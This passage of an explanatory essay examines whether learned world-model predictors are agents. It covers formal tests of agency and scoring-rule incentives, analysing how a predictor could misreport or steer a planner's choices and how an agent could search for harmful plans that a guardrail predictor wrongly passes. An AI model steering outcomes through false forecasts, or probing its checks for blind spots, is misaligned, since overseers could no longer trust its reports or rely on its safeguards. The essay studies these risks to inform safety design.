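| Train further on positions corrected with the simulator | 82% |

The round-trip check uses a small extra network to infer which actions should have produced the forecast states. It penalises a plan whose actions do not match the inferred ones.

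The predicted cost barely separated failing plans from working ones, scoring 0.51 where 0.5 is chance. People checking the predicted outcomes would also have struggled to spot bad plans, since nearly all the failing plans were forecast to end in a realistic-looking state.

Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, and the other six lost at most 8%. Planning again after acting also helps. On Wall, with searches of only ten rounds and a second plan allowed, the planner succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it.

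*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, adds that even small errors accumulate over a long forecast once the planner drives the model into states that training rarely covered. The paper proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and training the model further on them. The training data is then no longer fixed, because the model's own forecasts help select the situations it learns from.

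### Agents contain predictors, but predictors need not contain agents

A recent theorem seems to bring predictors and agents closer still. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to meet a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The conditions are:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules do not change, and every state is reachable from every other.
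- The agent observes the whole state, and its policy always returns the same action for the same history and goal.
- For every goal made of up to n sub-goals, with n greater than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to an ideal agent. Let P be the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s'. The policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

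|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 21 sub-goals and at most 0.01 for goals with 2,001.

In the proof, a tester offers the agent a choice between two bets and observes its first move. Suppose the corridor robot, whose wheels slip one time in ten, is an ideal agent. The tester tells it to try stepping right from position 5 ten times and to choose a bet with its first action. If it first steps left, it wins when at most k of the ten attempts succeed. If it first steps right, it wins when more than k succeed. With k = 8, the second bet wins 74% of the time, so the robot first steps right. With k = 9, the first bet wins 65% of the time, so it first steps left. From this switch at 9 out of 10, the tester can infer the success probability of 0.9 without looking inside the robot.

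The theorem does not cover agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action, which Richens and colleagues show need not have learned these probabilities. Even when someone can extract a model from an agent's policy, the agent may not use that model to plan. But experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest that the main result is fairly robust. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the probabilities with low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

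The converse, that every accurate world model contains an agent, does not follow. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older procedures. Planning takes a model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a model and a policy and infers the goal. Their theorem takes a policy and its goals and recovers the model. Each procedure needs two of the three to find the third, so a model alone determines neither a goal nor a policy. The corridor predictor, for instance, worked equally well for the trips to 8 and to 2.

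The theorem still gives the fourth view some support. Richens and colleagues point out that someone with an accurate model can work out good policies for any well-defined objective without gathering more data. An agent that can handle many goals must have learned how its environment works, and whoever builds an excellent predictor has already done that learning. Turning the predictor into an agent then takes only a goal and enough computing power to search for a good policy.

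### What separation still buys

Keeping the predictor separate is useful even if someone is bound to build an agent around it. The goal stays only in the scoring step, as it stays in the cost module in LeCun's design, so engineers can read it, change it and see which plans were rejected.

A separate predictor can also check an agent's proposed actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the probabilities that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service, and open a new security hole. Other software compares these estimates with preset limits, then allows the patch, requests human approval or blocks it. The predictor only has to estimate the consequences of an action it is given, so it doesn't need to search for actions itself.

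When a predictor is used to check an agent's proposals, the agent may search for a harmful one that the predictor wrongly passes. Suppose the predictor passes one harmful proposal in 1,000, and its errors are independent. An agent that can submit 1,000 variants of a harmful plan then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A predictor inside a planner has the same problem, because the planner's search also selects for the predictor's mistakes.

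In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, Bengio described this danger himself. A policy much smarter than its guardrail could find the cases that the guardrail gets wrong, as people find prompts that get round a language model's restrictions. Part of his answer is to have the predictor estimate the uncertainty in each of its probabilities, so that the system can reject questions it cannot answer reliably. In the example of the 100 strange plans, subtracting three standard deviations from every estimate would make the planner choose an ordinary plan.

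That remedy requires a way to tell where the predictor is unreliable. Disagreement among several predictors is a common measure of unreliability, and using it on Wall raised success from 39% to 61%, well short of the 82% reached with correct labels. The gap probably remains because predictors trained on the same mislabelled positions make the same mistake, so their predictions agree even where they are wrong.

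Wiblin also put the fourth view to Bengio. Critics had said it would be too easy to turn LawZero's predictor into an agent, because a user could ask how likely each action is to achieve a goal and take the one with the highest probability. Bengio replied that he plans to do essentially that. He would ask for the probability that an action meets both the user's goal and a safety goal, and build a policy from the answers. He conceded that his earlier talks had put too much emphasis on the predictor not being an agent.

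He therefore agrees that the step is short but thinks a careful designer can take it safely. The guardrail comes first in LawZero's programme and the agent second. In April he said the mathematics behind the predictor's guarantees could be reused for the agent, but the theorem LawZero published in July covers only the predictor.

The design does not prevent a less careful person from taking the same step. Bengio acknowledged that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself, and concluded that technical safety is not enough without international agreements. Karnofsky had reached a similar conclusion about tools in 2012, when he looked to security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

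## Tests of agency applied to a predictor

People who disagree about whether a predictor is an agent may mean different things by "agent". Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed more exact tests, but the answer still depends on which system one tests. The three relevant systems are a predictor trained on fixed data and considered alone, a predictor that keeps learning in a closed loop, and the combination of a predictor, a planner and a cost module.

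### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes his three levels of explanation. The physical stance relies on a system's physical properties, the design stance on how its makers designed it to work, and the intentional stance on its beliefs and desires.

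The complete corridor robot is a good candidate for the intentional stance. Someone who knows that its goal is to reach position 8 can predict its next step from anywhere in the corridor without knowing how the planner searches.

The design stance is enough to predict what the predictor alone will do. Saying that it believes the robot is at 5 and wants to report where a step right will lead gives the same prediction as saying that it adds one. The physical stance is useless for a network with 300 million parameters, but the design stance still works, because the network's designers gave it the job of returning roughly what the camera will show next. Attributing desires to the predictor would help only if this predicted something that the job description missed, such as forecasts that went wrong whenever a wrong forecast would bring about a particular outcome.

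The same applies to the closed loop that trapped the robot between 4 and 5. The predictor has one wrong entry and never receives the data that would correct it. This explains the behaviour just as well as a desire to keep the robot where the predictor's forecasts are correct would. It also implies that pushing the robot right from 5 a few times would correct the error.

### Comparing agents with devices

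Dennett's proposal leaves open how much more useful the intentional stance has to be. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a probability. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it tries to maximise. Starting from even odds, an observer who has seen some behaviour calculates

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

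M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to that behaviour, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. Simpler descriptions can have more weight in both averages.

Orseau and his co-authors take three informal examples from Dennett. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is an agent, even though it only reacts to the board, because "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its parameters.

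The corridor robot shows how the calculation works. Suppose the only device under consideration steps right with a fixed probability r, wherever it is, and every value of r is equally likely beforehand. The only agents are one that wants to reach 2 and one that wants to reach 8. Each makes mistakes at a fixed rate, again with every value equally likely. The robot walks from 3 to 8. Both kinds of description give those five steps a probability of 1/6, so the result is a tie. The observer then puts the robot at 10, and it walks left to 8. For all seven steps,

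M_d = ∫ r⁵(1 − r)² dr = 1/168

M_g = ½ × (1/8 + 1/168) = 11/168

P(agent | behaviour) = 11/12

The goal of reaching 8 explains why the robot walked left from 10, which a fixed tendency to step right does not. The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. If they included the reactive rule "step right if below 8, otherwise step left", that rule would explain the seven steps as well as the goal does.

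For a predictor, "it computes where the robot will go" and "it wants its forecast to match where the robot goes" are about equally simple descriptions, so the predictor is a borderline case, like the thermostat. "It wants the robot to reach 8" fits less well because it implies that forecasts will favour 8, and accurate forecasts that the robot will go elsewhere count against it. This is still true in a closed loop, where forecasts affect what the robot does, unless the predictor's errors start to favour a particular outcome.

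### Changing what actions do

A comparison based only on observed behaviour can mistake luck for purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects.

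Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. When a tester changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left.

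The tester intervenes on a mechanism, the rule that determines how one variable depends on others. In the mouse example, the tester changes the probability that the cheese is on the right and keeps the change in place for every trial, so that the mouse can learn of it and adopt a new decision rule. Moving the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning would not test anything, since the mouse could not adapt.

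Two further checks identify what the system is adapting for:

- To find out whether the system values a variable for its own sake, the tester disconnects everything that the variable affects. If the system still adapts to changes in how that variable arises, the variable is a utility. The mouse's position fails this check, because the mouse stops caring about slipping once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.
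- To find out whether an output is a decision, the tester disconnects everything that the output affects. A decision rule should then stop responding, because it no longer has anything to achieve.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether the system includes the process that made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent. Similarly, they consider a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally not to be an agent once it is frozen, but they do consider the training process to be one.

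### Accuracy as a utility

The same procedure works on the corridor predictor. Let F be its forecast, N the robot's actual next position and W the accuracy score:

W = −(F − N)²

Kenton and colleagues analyse in this way a critic that predicts the reward for each action. They treat the critic's prediction as a decision and its accuracy as its utility. For a predictor trained on coin-toss records, the tester could proceed as follows.

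1. Change the corridor so that each step covers two positions, record new data and retrain. The forecast for a step right from 5 changes from 6 to 7.
2. Restore the corridor, but score forecasts against the position plus ten. After retraining, the forecast is 16.
3. Make the score ignore the forecast. Training now has nothing to correct, so the forecasts stop responding to changes in the scoring rule.
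4. Restore the link between forecast and score, but make the score ignore where the robot went. The forecasts stop responding to changes in the corridor.

Steps 2 and 3 identify the forecast as a decision and accuracy as its utility. Step 4 shows that the robot's position is not a utility, because it mattered only through the score. A frozen predictor would have kept forecasting 6, so the predictor passes the test only together with its training.

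The predictor together with its training counts as an agent that controls its own outputs, but this does not give the predictor any aims in the world. The score depends on both the forecast and the robot's position, but in training on fixed recordings, the forecast cannot affect the position. When the corridor changes, training can therefore improve the score only by changing the forecast.

Kenton and colleagues give a similar example with a thermometer. If a model includes the thermometer and whether its reading is correct, but not the thermometer's blueprint, their procedure labels the thermometer a decision that optimises correctness. They find this reasonable because somebody chose to produce that kind of thermometer to get correct readings. The label is not evidence that the thermometer has any preference about the room's temperature.

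In a closed loop, forecasts affect where the robot goes, so training could in principle improve the predictor's score by changing the robot's path. A tester could check for this by changing how the planner uses forecasts, keeping the corridor the same, and retraining the predictor. A step right from position 5 leads to position 6 whatever the planner does, so an accurate predictor would still forecast 6 after retraining.

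This experiment can produce a false alarm. If the trapped robot's planner began to choose steps by coin toss, the robot would sometimes step right from 5, and the predictor would correct its error. The forecast would change with the planner, but only because the new planner supplied the missing data. The tester therefore has to compare planners that try the same steps about equally often. Whether closed-loop training teaches predictors to exploit their influence is a separate empirical question.

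### Testing the planner and predictor together

Suppose someone reverses the corridor robot's motors, so that the command "right" moves it left. If the predictor is frozen, the planner keeps sending "right" and the robot moves away from 8. Once the predictor has learned the effect of the reversed motors, the planner sends "left". The robot passes the test if its predictor keeps learning, or if the test includes the engineers who would retrain it.

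A robot that no longer learns still turns round at once when an engineer changes its goal from 8 to 2, which resembles adaptation. It would also switch commands if its motors were disconnected, because its predictor would still forecast movement. Strictly, it therefore fails the requirement that a decision rule stop responding when its output has no effect. This result is harsh for a machine that pursues whatever goal it receives, and it shows how much the definition depends on learning.

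Kenton and colleagues warn against analysing the parts of an actor-critic system too separately. In their example, the critic tries to predict rewards accurately, and the actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent can wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. In the correct model, the actor and the critic are both agents, and together they steer the world towards high reward. This is easier to see in a simpler model that treats them as one agent.

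One proposal for making recommender systems safer was to reward them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, to remove the incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and his co-authors object that developers usually train such a model on past clicks, so a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model and then the recommendations. On their reading, the system still influences its users in a goal-directed way, even though it optimises only a prediction. A robot that plans with a learned predictor has the same structure.

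### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, which allows for degrees, as LawZero's three pillars of agency do. They also object that Kenton's procedure depends on which variables the analyst labels as mechanisms, so relabelling essentially the same model can make an agent appear or disappear.

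Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U. For every level of success at U, they take the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so that the model assumes as little as possible. They then pick the level that best predicts the real decisions. With n options, the score for one decision is

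MEG = max E[log p_model(decision) − log(1/n)]

where p_model is the probability that the model gives to the decision and the logarithms are natural. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect. A predictor trained on fixed data and taken by itself cannot affect the robot, so it scores zero for every goal about the robot's position. When the utility function is accuracy, an error-free corridor predictor scores log 11 ≈ 2.40 per forecast, the maximum for 11 possible positions. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system scores the maximum for some utility function over its own outputs, so this score is very weak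 evidence that the predictor is an agent.

The score becomes harder to interpret once a planner acts on the forecasts. Suppose the robot is at 5 with the goal of reaching 8, and its planner looks one step ahead. The predictor correctly forecasts that a step left leads to 4. The planner sends the robot right if the forecast for a step right is from 5 to 10, and left if it is from 0 to 3. A forecast of 4 gives a tie.

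If we assume that the predictor wants the robot to go right, the best model gives equal probability to the six forecasts that achieve this. The accurate forecast, 6, therefore scores

log(1/6) − log(1/11) = log(11/6) ≈ 0.61

An accurate predictor that has no goal for the robot's position gets a positive score because its correct forecast happens to send the robot right. The trapped robot's predictor, which forecasts 3, scores log(11/4) ≈ 1.01 for the goal of moving the robot left, although its error serves no purpose.

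Switching goals removes most of this false signal. If the goal is 8 half the time and 2 the other half, and the predictor isn't told which, both scores fall to log(11/10) ≈ 0.10. If the predictor really favoured one direction, its forecasts would have to keep sending the robot that way under both goals.

The planner and predictor, taken as one system, score log 2 ≈ 0.69 for each step towards 8, which is again the maximum for two options. If the robot receives different goals on different trips, the utility function must depend on the goal as well as the position. Otherwise, its trips to 8 and 2 can look like indecision.

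A system can also have a goal and still score low. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues scored optimal policies for goals of different sizes. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 when the goal was a single square to 18.9 when it covered four, because success at an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. The score may also be misleadingly low if testers do not measure the variable that a system cares about. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides. Calculating it also requires running different policies in the environment, which is much harder in a street than in a simulated corridor.

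### Minimal agency

The tests so far check whether a system's behaviour fits a goal, wherever the goal came from. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires more. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings (individuality), be an active source of its interactions with them (asymmetry) and regulate those interactions according to norms (normativity). The paper defines agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. It finds genuine agency even in very simple cell-like systems, and its definition does not require an agent to be alive.

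A predictor trained on fixed data does not meet these conditions. Engineers decide where it begins and ends, and they choose the training error that measures its success. It returns a forecast only when something queries it, and its forecasts do not help it continue to exist. In a closed loop, a forecast can preserve an error, as it did for the trapped robot, but the parameter file would survive just as well without that error.

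A robot with a planner comes closer to meeting this definition, especially if its intrinsic cost rises when the battery runs low, because it would then act to keep itself running. But its designers wrote that cost, and a robot with a flat battery can be recharged later, whereas a cell that stops regulating itself falls apart. Someone who accepts the definition could deny that even LeCun's complete machine is an agent and still worry about what it does.

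### Whether agency can be measured objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard think such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. Several of their arguments are variations on the mouse example.

Random and optimal behaviour look the same in three variations on the example of a mouse and cheese. In the first, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. In the second, a stone, which cannot move, replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the proof about utilities a system cannot affect may already cover the stone, but they think whether it covers the black hole depends on what "affect" means.

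These examples are weaker objections to MEG than they seem. If every choice leads to the same utility, the only model available is random choice, and the score is zero whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. But a score of zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal, which is correct in all three cases.

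Their argument about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or not to be hungry, and we cannot tell which from its behaviour in one maze. Likewise, we cannot tell from a predictor's high accuracy on recordings whether it aims at accuracy on each forecast, accuracy over a long period, or neither. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the same difficulty applies to classifiers trained to detect goals in a network's internal activity.

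Agency is harder to measure when systems depend on each other. If two mice compete for cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Predictors and planners can depend on each other in a similar way, since the planner acts on the predictions and the predictor learns from what the planner does. Kenton's framework can represent such loops, but applying it to a car among dozens of pedestrians would be harder.

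Abel and colleagues make a more general claim. They split the account of Barandiaran and his co-authors into four conditions and argue that each depends on a choice made by the observer:

- where the boundary of the system lies
- which variables decide whether it is the source of its own actions
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting

Abel and his co-authors call these choices a reference frame. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. An analyst therefore needs a further principle to rule out trivial goals. The analyst can also draw the boundary around every layer of a neural network or only the last few, which changes what the agent is. Abel and his co-authors offer a philosophical argument, not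 a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. *Discovering Agents* had already acknowledged that its labels depend on which variables the analyst includes.

Much of the disagreement about predictors fits this description. LeCun draws the boundary around the trained network, Kenton's test usually has to include the training process, and people who hold the fourth view consider the network together with the loop someone might write around it. They can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the predictor is an agent.

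However, some answers are still better than others. Once we choose the variables, an experiment can test whether a forecast would change if only its effects changed, and we can describe that experiment without the word "agent". The result that a system cannot steer what it cannot affect also still holds, provided we include every route by which a forecast might have an effect. Safety is a good reason to choose variables such as where the robot goes and whom it might hurt. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also favours interventions, to distinguish a mechanism that stores a goal from the mere appearance of one.

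The table gives the verdict of each test when the variables of interest are the forecasts and the robot's position.

| Test | Predictor trained on fixed data | Predictor retrained in a closed loop | Predictor joined to a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Not an agent, since the design stance predicts as much | The same, unless its errors follow an outcome | Agent |
| Agent or device (Orseau) | Borderline for accuracy, device for the robot's position | The same, unless its errors follow an outcome | Agent, if simple devices explain its behaviour less well |
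| Adaptation to changed effects (Kenton) | Not an agent when frozen; with its training, an agent over its own forecasts | With its training, an agent over its forecasts; over the world only if it adapts to their effects | Agent if the predictor keeps learning or the test includes its retraining |
| Goal-directedness score (MacDermott) | Maximal for accuracy if error-free, zero for the robot's position | Can be positive for the robot's position even if accurate | High for the goal it receives |
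| Minimal agency (Barandiaran) | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent, though a robot that keeps itself charged comes closer |

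## Whether a predictor is rewarded for steering when its forecasts guide the choice

A predictor trained on fixed recordings can lower its error only by forecasting better. Once a planner uses the forecasts to direct a robot and engineers score them against what happens next, the predictor can also lower its error by making forecasts that send the robot somewhere easier to predict. Whether training rewards this steering depends on the scoring rule, how the planner chooses, and what the training procedure does with the score. Much of the theory comes from research on how to pay human experts for honest advice.

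### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which can serve as an expert's pay or a network's training error. The rule is proper if an expert can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what she believes, and strictly proper if she expects a worse score from any other report. The difference matters because a rule can be proper without giving her any reason to be accurate. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of paying an expert $5 whatever happens.

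Squared error is strictly proper. If an event has true probability p and the forecast is r, the error is (1 − r)² when the event happens and r² when it doesn't. The expected error is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term (r − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p. The term p(1 − p) is the error that remains even with a perfect forecast, because the event is uncertain. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a probability of 0.1, and zero for a certainty.

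A weather forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p, so she can improve her expected score only by being accurate. A forecaster whose forecast influences the event can also change its variance. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) observes that strictly proper scoring rules give better expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain, so they reward such a forecaster for making the outcome more certain.

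### When only the chosen action gets a score

Suppose a planner must choose between two actions. Action A's true probability of success is 0.6, and action B's is 0.1. The planner takes the action with the higher forecast, and the predictor is scored only on that forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected squared error | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.24 | 60% |
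| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | B | 0.45 | 10% |

If the predictor forecasts honestly, the planner chooses A and the expected error is 0.24. If it forecasts 0.05 for A, the planner chooses B and the expected error falls to 0.09. The planner never tries A, so the false forecast is never tested. Overstating B also leads the planner to choose B, but then the false forecast is scored and the expected error rises to 0.45. This scheme therefore rewards understating the better action but not overstating the worse one.

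Forecasts for B have the lower expected error because B nearly always fails, and near-certain failure is easy to predict. The predictor is therefore rewarded for steering the planner to B even if it has no preference for B. This conflict arises only when the better action is harder to predict. If A succeeded 95% of the time, an honest forecast for A would have an expected error of about 0.05, and steering the planner to B would raise the error.

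Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010 for a decision maker who takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extended the analysis to other ways of choosing, including random ones, and to more than two outcomes. No scoring rule is strictly proper when the forecasts alone determine the choice, because some false forecasts about untaken actions don't lower the predictor's score.

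A weaker guarantee is possible. Chen and Kash call a rule quasi-strictly proper if honesty is optimal and every optimal report is truthful about the actions that the decision maker might take. Othman and Sandholm found such a rule, which gives a forecast r the score

2r − r² = 1 − (1 − r)² after a success

−r² after a failure

This rule is squared error with the sign reversed, plus one point for every success. An honest forecast has an expected score of p², which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so steering the planner to B now lowers the predictor's expected score by 0.35. But the rule restores honest forecasting by rewarding the predictor when the planner succeeds, so engineers would have to specify in the predictor's training which outcomes count as success. LeCun's design keeps that information in the cost module.

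The arithmetic also assumes that the expert has no other interest in the decision. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) drops that assumption. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier adds a payment that offsets what the forecaster gains from each decision, which makes honesty optimal again. The mayor has to know the forecaster's interests to set the payment, and with partial knowledge can only limit the misreporting. If a predictor had acquired a hidden goal in training, nobody would know what to offset, so the predictor could still have a reason to steer even under a scoring rule that didn't itself reward steering.

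### Experts who correct one another

The direction of steering changes when a predictor is rewarded for improving on an earlier forecast. In a decision market, experts take turns revising a shared set of forecasts, and each earns her forecast's score minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for her correction. She steers the company towards the option whose forecast she corrected, although it is the worse investment.

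Such a market can also settle on a false forecast. In an example that Chen and Kash take from Othman and Sandholm, the true chances are 0.8 for one action and 0.75 for another, but the market's forecast for the second is 0.3. A trader who corrects it to 0.75 earns nothing, because the decision maker still takes the first action. If she instead reports 0.81, the decision maker takes the second action and she expects a profit. Later traders with the same beliefs gain nothing by correcting her, so the false forecast can remain.

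### Trying every action

A planner can make the false forecast for A risky by sometimes trying A anyway. Suppose it takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The table compares honest forecasts with the false forecast of 0.05 for A.

| How the planner chooses and scores | Expected error, honest | Expected error, false |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher forecast | 0.24 | 0.09 |
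| Tries the other action 10% of the time | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| The same, with each error divided by the action's probability | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Exploration alone is not enough here. The false forecast now carries an error of 0.54 whenever the planner tries A, but that happens only one time in ten. Dividing each error by the probability of the action taken makes up for this. An error on a rare action then counts ten times, and if π(a) is the probability that the planner takes action a, the expected total is

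Σ π(a) × error(a) / π(a) = Σ error(a)

Dividing the score by the probability of the chosen action cancels the planner's probabilities in the expected score. Every action then counts fully, however likely the planner is to take it, so the predictor cannot raise its expected score by changing the choice. Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper scoring rule exists whenever every action has some chance of being taken, and their general formula includes the same division.

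The drawback is that the planner must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. Chen and colleagues write that the forecasts let a decision maker understand its choice but not always act on that understanding. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking very bad actions at random and may not know the exact probabilities they assign. Very small probabilities also require enormous amounts of data. If a robot tests an action once in 10,000 choices, that one result counts 10,000 times, so a single unlucky result can outweigh all the others.

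Recording the data in advance avoids much of this problem. In the coin-toss dataset for the corridor robot, both directions had a probability of one half, so equal weights were correct and no forecast influenced the choices. Wang and Pfeiffer studied learning during use in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022). They simulated groups of learners that each held part of the information needed for a decision, and scored the learners' forecasts with strictly proper decision rules. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees a situation, picks one action and observes only that action's result, as a planning robot does.

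### Two predictors in competition

Hudson proposes a way to remove the reward for steering without trying bad actions or rewarding success. Two predictors forecast the results of the same actions, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's on the action taken. With more than two, each subtracts the average accuracy of the others. If a forecast moves the planner from action A to action B, whose result is easier to predict, both predictors benefit equally and the improvement cancels out.

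Suppose both predictors give 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, and the planner takes the action with the highest forecast from either one. The planner takes B, and both predictors score zero. If one predictor instead gives its honest forecast of 0.6 for A, the planner takes A. That predictor's expected error is 0.24 and the other's is 0.54, so the honest one gains 0.30. The shared false forecast is therefore not an equilibrium, because either predictor can score better by changing its own forecast alone.

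Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the planner takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and both forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this, and concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

The arrangement gives the predictor only a weak reason to be honest about actions the planner does not take. If the planner is willing to choose at random among acceptable actions, the forecasts for those actions must be honest too, and the planner never has to risk a catastrophic action. Even with many actions, the planner needs few comparisons, because it can compare one half of them with the other and repeat the process on the better half. A thousand actions take about ten comparisons.

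The main weakness is that the proofs assume every predictor has the true probabilities. Two networks trained on the same mislabelled recordings would probably make the same mistake, as the five predictors in the door-and-room task did. The difference between their scores would then be zero, however wrong they were. Hudson lists the case where predictors have different information as an open theoretical problem.

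### "Predictors as Agents" and its retraction

A human expert can work out that a false forecast would be rewarded, but a network changes only through its training procedure, so a reward for steering may have no effect on it. The forum post *Predictors as Agents* argued that a powerful enough predictor would find the reward, but its author later withdrew the argument.

The post imagines a predictor that learns to forecast future video from a camera in an AI laboratory. The staff consult its forecasts, so the forecasts change what happens. An accurate forecast must therefore be a fixed point, meaning one that comes true once people have seen it. There may be several fixed points. For example, Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and checks the forecast. If it shows Alice denouncing him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it shows Alice supporting him,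 he makes peace, and she supports him. The post claims that the predictor would output whichever future it could forecast more accurately.

The post extended the claim to systems in which a policy relies on a predictor. The predictor could steer the whole system towards predictable situations, even ones where the policy did badly on its own objective. That would undermine LeCun's separation of the predictor from the goal, because the planner's choices would help the predictor score well.

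The author's retraction, placed at the top of the post, rests on a short calculation. Suppose the predictor gives the quarrel a probability of 70% and the reconciliation 30%, and people's reactions make each come true that often. If w is the probability that a retrained predictor gives to the quarrel, its expected error on this data under a logarithmic score is

−0.7 log w − 0.3 log(1 − w)

This is lowest at w = 0.7, so training does not shift probability between the quarrel and the reconciliation, even if the reconciliation is much easier to forecast in detail. Training only improves the details of each future separately.

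The proportions could still shift by chance, and the author expects simpler fixed points to receive more weight because learning methods favour simple patterns. The results might look odd, but they would not come from a search for the most predictable future. The retraction applies to a model trained to match its data, not to every way of choosing a predictor.

### What a training step follows

The planner with actions A and B shows why the retraction holds more widely. Let e(a) be the expected error on action a, and π(a) the probability that the planner takes it. The error in use is the sum of π(a) × e(a). A small change to the predictor alters this total in two ways:

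change in error = Σ π(a) × (change in e(a)) + Σ e(a) × (change in π(a))

The first sum covers changes in error from better or worse forecasts for the actions taken. The second covers changes from shifting towards actions with lower error, which is how steering reduces the error. Ordinary training adjusts the network to fit records of what the robot did. The actions in those records are already fixed, so the calculation contains only the first sum.

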